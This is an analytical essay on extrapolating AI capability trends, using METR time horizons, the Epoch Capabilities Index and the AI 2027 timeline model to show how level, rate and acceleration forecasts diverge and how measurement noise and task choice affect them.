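# Extrapolating AI progress from its level, its rate or its acceleration

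## What does it mean to hold the level, the rate or the acceleration of AI progress fixed?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a record of what AI systems could do at different dates and extend it forward, which requires assuming that something will stay the same. Some forecasters assume that future systems will be able to do roughly what today's systems can do. Others assume that systems will keep improving at their recent speed, or that the speed will keep changing, so that progress keeps getting faster or slower. Two people who agree on every past data point can still expect very different things of the 2030s because they made different assumptions, often without noticing that they were making one.

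The vocabulary of motion makes the choice exact. A capability measure is any number that tracks how much AI systems can do, such as a score on a test. Call its value y(t), with t counted in years from today. Let y₀ be the value today, v the speed at which it is rising today, in units per year, and a the yearly change in that speed. Three projections follow:

- A level forecast leaves the measure where it is: y(t) = y₀.
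- A rate forecast extends the current speed: y(t) = y₀ + vt.
- An acceleration forecast extends the change in speed as well: y(t) = y₀ + vt + ½at².

A hypothetical index stands at 150 and is rising by 15 points a year, and that rate is increasing by 2 points per year every year. For four years from now, the level forecast is 150, the rate forecast is 210 and the acceleration forecast is 226. If the rate were instead falling by 2 points per year every year, the acceleration forecast would be 194, so an acceleration forecast can be more cautious than a rate forecast. Mathematicians call the three formulas zeroth-, first- and second-order approximations, after the highest power of t in each.

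### Covid cases, hospital beds and Tesla

In his lecture chapter *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt calls level forecasts zeroth-order and rate forecasts first-order. He illustrates level forecasts with a student who thinks through the problems in a homework assignment and plans on seven hours, although the last three assignments each took between 12 and 16. The student would have made a better estimate by assuming that this one would take about as long as those. The same method works for some public statistics. For example, the United States deported 332,227 people in 2016 and, under a different president, 337,287 in 2018.

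Assuming that things would stay the same worked badly in February 2020. A person thinking about the new coronavirus could have assumed that the world in general, the number of free intensive-care beds or the number of cases would be the same at the end of March. Steinhardt thinks most people would have rejected the assumption about cases, which were visibly rising, yet they planned as if the world in general would not change. Those beliefs were inconsistent, because extending the trend in cases implied full wards and a changed world. A forecaster who extended trends still had to choose the right one, since the beds had not begun to fill and extending the trend in free beds implied almost no change.

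Steinhardt uses Tesla as an example of the opposite outcome. Tesla's revenue grew by around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace the company would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. The rate forecast for Tesla therefore contradicts the level forecast for the economy, in which no single company comes close to that size. Steinhardt guesses that the level forecast is closer to the truth in this case.

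Steinhardt gives no general rule for such conflicts and leaves the question to his students as an exercise. He does recommend looking for hard limits, and the Covid case had one too. Cases were doubling about every 4.5 days, and if that trend had continued, everyone on Earth would have been infected within four months. Extending the trend worked better than assuming no change over a few weeks, but it failed over a few months. Steinhardt adds that people tend to underestimate how long trends last, though he overestimated how long one of his own examples would last. The computing used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, and in early 2022 he would have expected that trend to continue for four more years. A footnote in a later edition of the lecture puts more recent growth at about twofold a year.

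Forecasts about AI can contain the same conflict. Someone might expect AI systems to keep improving at their recent rate and also expect jobs and output to stay as they are now. They would have to give up one of these expectations or explain why much more capable systems would not change the economy.

### A constant rate depends on the scale

"Extend the line" is still an incomplete instruction, because the line depends on the scale. Equal distances represent equal additions on an ordinary (linear) scale (1, 2, 3, 4) and equal multiples on a logarithmic scale (1, 2, 4, 8). Steinhardt draws a straight line through British case numbers from mid to late February 2020 on an ordinary scale, and it adds about 0.002 cases per million people each day. A straight line through the logarithm of the case numbers means growth by a constant percentage, or exponential growth. It predicts far more cases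 for the first half of March and fits what happened much better.

Suppose y is the base-2 logarithm of some quantity h, and y rises at a constant rate v. Then h(t) = h₀ × 2^(vt), so h has a doubling time of 1/v years.

Suppose h was half an hour six months ago and is one hour today. On an ordinary scale the rate is half an hour per half-year, and h reaches 3 hours in two years. On a logarithmic scale the rate is one doubling per half-year, and h reaches 16 hours in the same time. Both forecasts use the same two points and hold the rate constant. The level forecast is one hour on either scale. Acceleration is even more sensitive to the scale than the rate is, because even its sign can change. Growth with a fixed doubling time has positive acceleration when measured in hours but zero acceleration when measured in doublings. A claim that "the trend is constant" is therefore meaningless unless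 it specifies both the measure and the scale.

### The 50% time horizon

Two measures supply most of the evidence in arguments about AI trends. METR, a research non-profit, publishes the better known one, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

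They started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run up to 30 times faster.

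Skilled professionals then made more than 800 timed attempts at most of the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it use tools, and an automatic scorer marked every run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a falling S-shaped curve to that decline, one curve per model:

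p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. So h, the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, is the model's time horizon. The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line to the points. In the original data, the slope of the line corresponded to h doubling about every seven months.

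The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8 on the same curve. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is a stricter measure, but it adds little independent evidence, because two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve. Oddly, this means a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely solves, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes.

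The measure describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time for which an AI system can work on its own. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

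The human completion times are also long, because they are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer. On a small set of METR's programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. This matters a great deal for the level but much less for the rate. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line on a logarithmic plot is too high, but its slope is unchanged. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a sample of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

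The slope still depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger suite (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. The formula sets no upper limit on h, but METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present suite, which has too few long tasks.

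### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests for AI, into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No model has taken all the tests, and the older tests are far too easy for new models. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a statistical technique from school examinations for comparing pupils who sat different papers.

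Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as σ(α × (C − D)), with the same σ as in METR's curve. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores climb as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together, choosing the values that best fit the whole table of scores. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch can place models tested on only one of them on a common scale.

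Unlike a percentage score, C can take any value, and when models max out one benchmark, harder ones still distinguish between them. In practice, this requires a steady supply of harder benchmarks, because a model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

Epoch sets the units by convention, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scoring every other model relative to those two. As with degrees Celsius, scores can be compared by difference but not by ratio. A model at 165 is 15 points above GPT-5, but calling it "10% more capable" would be meaningless. Neither this calculation nor METR's estimates of h use release dates, so if either measure rises steadily over time, that is not a result of how it was constructed.

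### Why a single percentage score extrapolates badly

Epoch's formula also shows that a trend line through one benchmark can mislead, because scores can rise unevenly while ECI rises steadily. Epoch gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. If the best model's ECI rises by 15 points a year, from 120 to 135, 150 and 165, the expected scores on ARC-AGI are 0.5%, 10%, 72% and 98%.

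Capability rose at a constant rate throughout, but the percentages barely moved at first, then jumped, then rose more slowly. A rate forecast made at the 10% mark would have predicted a next score of about 20%, and one made at 72% would have predicted 134%. The same progress would look almost gradual on a benchmark of equal difficulty with a gentler slope. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

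Straight-line extrapolation can be very wrong when scores are near the floor. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers tasks such as remote office work and robotics, which had no good benchmarks at the time. He argues that AI systems would have scored so poorly on such benchmarks that a straight line might have put mastery decades or even centuries away, mostly because scores rise slowly at the bottom of an S-shaped curve.

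A test's mix of problems also distorts its scores. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model whose score rises by 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required, and the score would be the same either way. The essay accepts benchmark scores as a rough ranking of models and a record of milestones, but rejects most trend lines drawn through them. It counts METR's time horizon among the few measures with more natural units.

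### A straight line and an exponential for the same progress

Plotted on ordinary scales, the ECI rises almost in a straight line, while the time horizon curves sharply upwards. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two plots show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve has also risen roughly in a straight line, though more steeply since 2024. Lewis calculates that each additional 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in the share solved appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

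People dispute whether minutes or their logarithm comes closer to "real" capability. METR measured 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suspects that the time humans need rises very steeply as tasks get harder, so that modest gains in ability allow much longer tasks. But he grants that labour is priced by the hour, and that a system able to do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. He ends up thinking that no axis measures capability itself. Still, the Opus comparison seems a good reason to take the logarithm before talking about a constant rate, as METR does when fitting its trend. A rate forecast of the time horizon then means a fixed doubling time, and an upward acceleration forecast means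 a doubling time that keeps shrinking, known as superexponential growth.

Even then the steps are not quite equal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. But this seems to have only a limited effect on the overall trend. The paper also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's plot may therefore show ability fairly well, with labels in minutes that are somewhat off.

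### The soft level forecast, and who uses which projection

Hardly anyone defends the strict level forecast, in which AI in ten years can do what it does now and nothing else changes. In the more common, softer version, AI does tasks more cheaply and with better results, but the list of tasks it can do stays nearly fixed or grows only into neighbouring ones. This combines a level forecast for the breadth of AI with a rate forecast for its cost. Erdil's example is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 worked from the tasks that existing systems could plausibly take over and estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for what he calls "LLMs, but better" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots), but he doubts that AI will stay that narrow.

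Soft level forecasts are most common among economists who estimate AI's effects on jobs and output, but some economists forecast differently. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years, extended that speed, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. This is a rate forecast with a very low rate. Groups that measure AI systems, such as METR and Epoch AI, mostly publish rate forecasts. Upward acceleration forecasts come largely from people who expect AI to take over AI research, as in the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Downward acceleration forecasts come from a more varied group. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's own data are compatible with a plateau, whereas the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace but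 still considers general human-level AI likely within a few years. For forecasts more than a few years ahead, Erdil himself prefers not to anchor on the present level or rate, and starts from the computing power and training data that a human brain needs.

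## Why do the three projections end up so far apart?

Projections that share a starting point can separate within a few years. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This example rounds that to 12 hours and calculates when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours), which is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours), which is 7.4 doublings away. The dates below are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts.

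A level forecast needs no more information than this. A rate forecast also needs a doubling time. The example uses both seven months, METR's long-run figure, and four months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023. An acceleration forecast also needs a rule for how the doubling time changes. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a simple rule in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It gives this kind of growth a probability of 40% to 45%. It gives 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% more time, and the rest to a constant doubling time.

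| Projection from 12 hours in February 2026 | Horizon after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | never | never |
| Rate: doubling every 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours | 424 hours | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |
| Rate: doubling every 4 months | 96 hours | 768 hours | 6,100 hours | 15 months (May 2027) | 30 months (August 2028) |
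| Acceleration: 4 months, then 10% longer each time | 81 hours | 366 hours | 1,280 hours | 17 months (July 2027) | 41 months (July 2029) |
| Acceleration: 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 125 hours | 5,000 hours | 45 million hours | 13 months (March 2027) | 22 months (December 2027) |

After a year, the three projections that begin with a four-month doubling are still close together, at 81, 96 and 125 hours. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so METR could hardly tell the projections apart from one measurement in early 2027, even if it had tasks long enough for that measurement. Two years later, the slowest projection is still under one working year and the fastest has passed 20,000 working years.

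Whether a forecast extrapolates level, rate or acceleration is a poor guide to how fast the predicted progress is. Two rate forecasters, one assuming a doubling time of seven months and the other four, differ by 22 months on when AI will reach tasks that take a person a working year. The forecaster assuming four months differs from the upward acceleration forecaster by only eight months.

### An infinite horizon after 40 months

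The last row of the table has a strange property that comes from adding up the doubling times. Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take:

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … + T₀(1 − α)^(n−1) = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

With T₀ = 4 and α = 0.1, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, which gives 13 months for 3.8 doublings and 22 months for 7.4. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 40 months but never reaches it. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits before June 2029. Solving for the horizon after t months gives h(t) = 12 × (1 − t/40)^(−6.58), which divides by zero at t = 40.

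The blogger titotal derived the general result in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Lifland and Jurkovic started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so their superexponential curve reached infinity after 45 months. Titotal entered 2030 into the formula and got a negative number with an imaginary part.

The projected horizon always becomes infinite at T₀/α, regardless of the starting horizon or the target. As titotal points out, a forecast that started from a horizon of one nanosecond would still reach a trillion years before that time. The present level therefore hardly affects the result, which seems a serious weakness in a forecast that is supposed to rest on what AI systems can do now.

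The timing depends heavily on the shortening fraction. If each doubling took 5% less time instead of 10%, the example would reach a working year after 25 months and infinity after 80. At 20%, it would reach them after 16 and 20 months. Lifland and Jurkovic originally fixed the fraction at 10% in every simulation, and titotal objected that they had not justified the number or accounted for uncertainty about it. Lifland's later version of the model did account for that uncertainty.

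Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that any researcher in the field believes a real quantity would become infinite. Researchers typically expect their model to stop matching reality before then. He compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well but later turns out to have been the lower part of an S-curve. A curve that heads for infinity could be accurate for a short time and still cover a very large range of capability. Ord also doubts that a cycle of AI systems improving AI systems could become arbitrarily short, which a true infinity would require.

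AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the infinity a more concrete meaning. The time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI system that did better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, even if it still couldn't solve many problems. The group adds that some of its critics think the horizon measures how hard a task is in itself, for instance by how many steps it has. On that view, there will always be a harder task, so an infinite horizon makes no sense.

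The group's definition makes an infinite horizon possible, but it doesn't support the 10% figure or a date 40 months away. In the example, the projection stops being useful well before then, since after three years it gives a horizon hundreds of times longer than a human career. At most, we can conclude from the 40 months that this rule must fail before June 2029, either because the doubling times stop shrinking or because human working time no longer measures anything relevant.

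Forecasts of this kind also change a lot when someone corrects their mistakes. Lifland and Jurkovic were predicting when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do all the programming of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. After titotal and another critic found mistakes in the model, the AI Futures Project fixed them and made a few other improvements. Lifland's median date in the time-horizon version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

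### The window sets the rate

Anyone making a rate forecast has to decide how much of the past counts as "recent". The table gives the doubling times METR published in January 2026 for three starting years. It also shows the growth per year that each implies, and the time needed to get from 12 hours to a working year at that rate.

| First year of data | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 hours to a working year | Doubling time on METR's older task suite |
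|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48 months | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 32 months | 165 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 21 months | 109 days |

A rate forecast that extends the trend since 2024 at a constant pace reaches a working year after 21 months. Over this distance, an acceleration forecast that starts with a four-month doubling and shortens each later one by 10% takes about as long.

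The last column shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the tasks. With METR's newer suite, the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The two suites' estimates since 2019 agree partly because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks.

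Doubling times get shorter down each column, as expected if progress had sped up. A straight line fitted to a steadily accelerating trend gives the trend's speed at the middle of the window, so the estimate is out of date by half the window's length. The midpoints of METR's three windows are around mid-2022, mid-2024 and early 2025. A jump in speed would produce the same pattern of shortening doubling times, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one in METR's measure to October 2024.

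Short windows also contain few models. METR's new series has only 11 models that were the best of their time, and METR gives no margin of error for the trend since 2024. For the trend since 2023, its interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, or from about elevenfold to fivefold growth per year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR had six data points when it first suggested in 2025 that horizons might be doubling every three to five months.

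Choosing a window also means making an assumption about acceleration. A forecaster who extends the 89-day doubling time accepts that progress sped up in the past but assumes it has now stopped accelerating. One who extends the 196-day doubling time expects progress to slow to its average rate since 2019.

Lifland and Jurkovic dealt with this by considering trends over several periods. The doubling time was seven months in METR's data since 2019, 3.5 months in the same data since 2024, and 2.5 months on a separate programming benchmark since late 2023. They noted that the longer trends were more robust and the recent ones faster, and settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9. In the worked example, that range alone would mean reaching a time horizon of one working year in 18 to 66 months.

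titotal objected that a long-term forecast needs the long-term trend, and that a fast year may be a temporary bump. Moore's law, the decades-long trend of improvement in computer chips, had many such stretches. This is a good reason to distrust a window of a year or two. It's a weaker reason to go back to 2019, because a change that lasts looks just like a bump at first, and a long window will be slow to pick it up.

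### METR's correction of March 2026

Errors in the latest points of a series can look like a change in the rate, and METR found such an error in its own work. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized steep curves (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This moved the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models and tended to move it towards shorter tasks for weak ones.

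Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while earlier models changed less. The 12-hour figure in the worked example includes this correction, but the doubling times in the table do not, because METR published them in January, before the correction.

A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays every date in a rate forecast by a little over one month if the doubling time is four months, and by a little over two if it is seven. The slope of the trend seems to have barely changed. It could have changed more, because an error that raises the results of strong models and lowers those of weak ones makes the whole line too steep. A chart on Dror Poleg's website, which uses METR's results file with data to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. New models had also joined the series by then, so the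 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

### Noise does far more damage to an acceleration forecast

Every measured horizon differs somewhat from the true trend. These errors grow as a forecaster extends the trend, and they grow much faster when the forecast extrapolates acceleration. The reason is purely statistical and would apply to rainfall or house prices too.

Suppose there are n models, with release dates spread evenly over a window of T years. Let y be the logarithm of the horizon, in doublings, and suppose each measured y misses the trend by a random amount whose typical size is σ. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. When the forecaster fits a straight line, or a line plus a term in t², the standard errors are approximately:

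- for the slope: σ√12 / (T√n)
- for the coefficient of t², which is half the acceleration: σ√180 / (T²√n)

The 12 appears because evenly spread dates have a variance of T²/12 around the middle of the window. The 180 appears because the part of t² that a straight line can't fit has a variance of only T⁴/180. That leaves little variation from which to estimate the acceleration, so the estimate is poor.

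Extending both trends by one full window past the last data point puts the forecast 1.5T from the middle of the window. The forecast error from the slope grows in proportion to this distance, so it is 1.5 × √12, or about 5.2, times σ/√n. The error from the bend grows with the square of the distance and is (1.5² − 1/12) × √180, or about 29, times σ/√n. The 1/12 accounts for the way a curve with too much bend also sits too low in the middle. To shrink the bend's contribution to the size of the slope's, the acceleration forecaster would need about 31 times as many models.

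METR's series since 2023 has 11 leading models over about 2.7 years. If a factor of two each way represents two standard errors, σ is about half a doubling. A forecast for the middle of 2028 would then have an error of about 0.8 doublings from the slope, or a factor of 1.7 either way. The error from the acceleration would be about 4.4 doublings, or a factor of 21. These are typical errors, and errors of twice as many doublings would not be surprising.

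The same formulas show that even if doublings had been getting 10% shorter, 11 models over 2.7 years would probably not have shown it clearly, though they would not have ruled it out either. At the start of the worked example, the 10% rule raises the speed by about 0.85 doublings per year each year, and by less at earlier points on the same curve. The standard error of the acceleration is about 0.55 in the same units.

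Lengthening the window reduces uncertainty more than adding models does. Doubling the number of models reduces the standard errors of the slope and the acceleration by about 30% each. Spreading the same number of models over twice as many years halves the slope's error and cuts the acceleration's to a quarter. But a longer window also includes older models, from a period when progress may have had different causes.

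*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the ambiguity that these formulas predict. It used item response theory, the method behind the Epoch index, to fit four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. One was a straight line in ability, which means exponential growth in the horizon. Two others bent upwards and the last levelled off. All four fit the past results and predicted held-out data almost equally well. The levelling curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others all eventually did. A reader objected that the unusual shapes would do worse on the full record since 2019, but the fits remained close when the author added the older models. Ge and colleagues' S-curve, mentioned earlier, also fits much the same record.

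METR defends the exponential by pointing to its original paper, where an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also considers S-curves a poor choice for these data, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the points can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Both arguments are reasonable, but a test that rejects a hyperbola may not reject doubling times that shrink gently, and a ceiling may exist even if it is hard to locate.

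### Where the scatter comes from

The error in a single horizon estimate can depend on just a few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite then had only 14 tasks in that range. A company that trained its models on similar problems could have raised their measured horizons without meaning to.

Opus 4.6 illustrates this sensitivity. When METR excluded tasks whose content is public, the model's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 scored far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR believes the scores are genuine and thinks the model is simply good at that type of task. Even so, starting the worked example from the lower figure would delay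 each date in the four-month rate forecast by three months.

In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The unexpected failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which made it cross 50% at a longer task length.

These problems are largest near the upper limit of the task suite, where the newest models' horizons fall. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, which would inflate the horizons of the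 best models. METR's rough adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR can't rule out that there is no effect.

The formulas above assume that errors are independent and that adding more models will average them out. An error that affects only the newest models doesn't average out, and it bends the end of the line, which looks like acceleration. An error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the slope.

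This also affects how to read METR's wide intervals. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, though the models came out 15 months apart. It concludes that the data show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. The overlap somewhat overstates how hard it is to tell the two models apart, because the intervals mostly reflect how much the results could change with a different set of tasks, and both models took the same ones. But the conclusion about short periods seems right, especially for detecting a change in the trend.

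### Five index points for one doubling

People who agree on the window and the data can also disagree because they track different measures. When Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index (ECI), it noted as a rule of thumb that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. By this rule, a rise in score from C₀ to C multiplies the horizon by 2^((C − C₀)/5).

Linear growth on the index therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon, measured in hours. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, this is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. Three more years at that pace would add 42 points to the index and multiply the time horizon by about 340, so the same forecast can sound like steady improvement or a revolution, depending on the measure.

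The 130-day figure almost exactly matches METR's doubling time since 2023, but the match depends partly on which time windows are compared. METR's doubling time since 2024 converts to about 21 ECI points a year, about 1.5 times as fast as the ECI has risen since late 2024.

Other evidence suggests that the conversion works well for models of roughly the current strength. Anthropic computes its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, took the scores from Anthropic's plot and fitted a straight line relating them to the logarithm of METR's horizon. For the 50% horizon, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The post predicted horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's suite probably couldn't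 confirm values that high.

A good fit over the measured range doesn't guarantee that the exchange rate will stay at 5 points. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year but a doubling of the horizon took only 4 points, the doubling time would fall from 130 days to 104. The horizon would then accelerate even though the ECI did not. Epoch cautions that other quantities need not rise in a straight line just because the ECI does.

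The AI Futures Project expects a divergence of this kind. Its best guess is that the ECI will rise in a straight line as effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows exponentially. It expects the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially over the same range, because the skills needed for a one-year task are mostly the same as those for a two-year task. Its members can therefore make a rate forecast for the ECI and an acceleration forecast for the time horizon without contradicting themselves. Lewis is more sceptical of both measures. He suggests that the speed-up both showed in 2024 may come from a shared measurement problem, in which case neither would independently confirm the other.

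### A stricter success bar mostly moves the level

Somebody who wants reliable AI systems may prefer the 80% horizon to the 50% one. On METR's curve, h₈₀ = h₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β), where h₈₀ and h₅₀ are the two horizons and β is the steepness of the model's curve. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so switching to it lowers the whole trend line without changing the doubling time. When METR compared ways of fitting its data, the version with one shared β predicted held-out tasks best.

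The measured rates are close. Lifland and Jurkovic give doubling times from 2019 to 2025 of 7.5 months for the 80% horizon and 7 months for the 50% horizon. But the levels are much further apart. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon.

In the worked example, if the horizon doubles every four months, requiring 80% success means it reaches a working year in 43 months instead of 30. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the delay is only from 22 months to 27, because the later doublings are so quick, and the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't change.

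The exact meaning of "80% success" matters for the same reason. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a random task of that length. Some tasks are far harder than their length suggests, which lowers the success rate on random tasks. The 80% horizons under the two definitions differ by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimates 21 minutes for the average task and less than one minute for the random one, while METR's original figure was about 15 minutes.

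Yet the post's dates for a very distant target, a horizon of 125 years, differ much less between the two definitions. With equal weight on the post's two upward-bending curves, the average-task definition gives June 2030 and the random-task definition gives April 2031. With a constant doubling time, the two definitions give dates about 1.7 years apart.

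## Why do some forecasters start from what AI can do now?

The level forecast in the worked example keeps the time horizon at 12 hours forever. Forecasters in business and economics take this method seriously. They call it the naive or no-change forecast because it repeats the last observed value, and they use it as a benchmark that many more elaborate methods fail to beat.

### The no-change forecast in competitions

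In the VN1 competition of 2024, more than 250 people and teams forecast online sellers' sales over 13 weeks, for more than 15,000 combinations of product and location. The organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, described the results in the journal Foresight (2025). He scored each entry by adding its total error to its overall bias, both as percentages of sales, so lower scores were better. The winners scored 46.4%, and the no-change forecast scored 50.7%. A contestant who submitted exactly that forecast came 12th.

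A moving average of the previous 12 weeks did far worse, at 80.5%. Contestants had data up to 1 January and had to forecast from 8 January. Vandeput thinks the moving average did worse because it included year-end sales, which made it too high. He doubts that the no-change forecast would have compared so well a few weeks later, and he usually advises against it as a benchmark because it is too easy to beat.

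The longest record comes from the M-competitions, named after Spyros Makridakis. In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (1982), Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 time series. They cited three earlier papers that found complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. The fourth competition used 100,000 series. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), only one of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat a no-change forecast with a seasonal correction.

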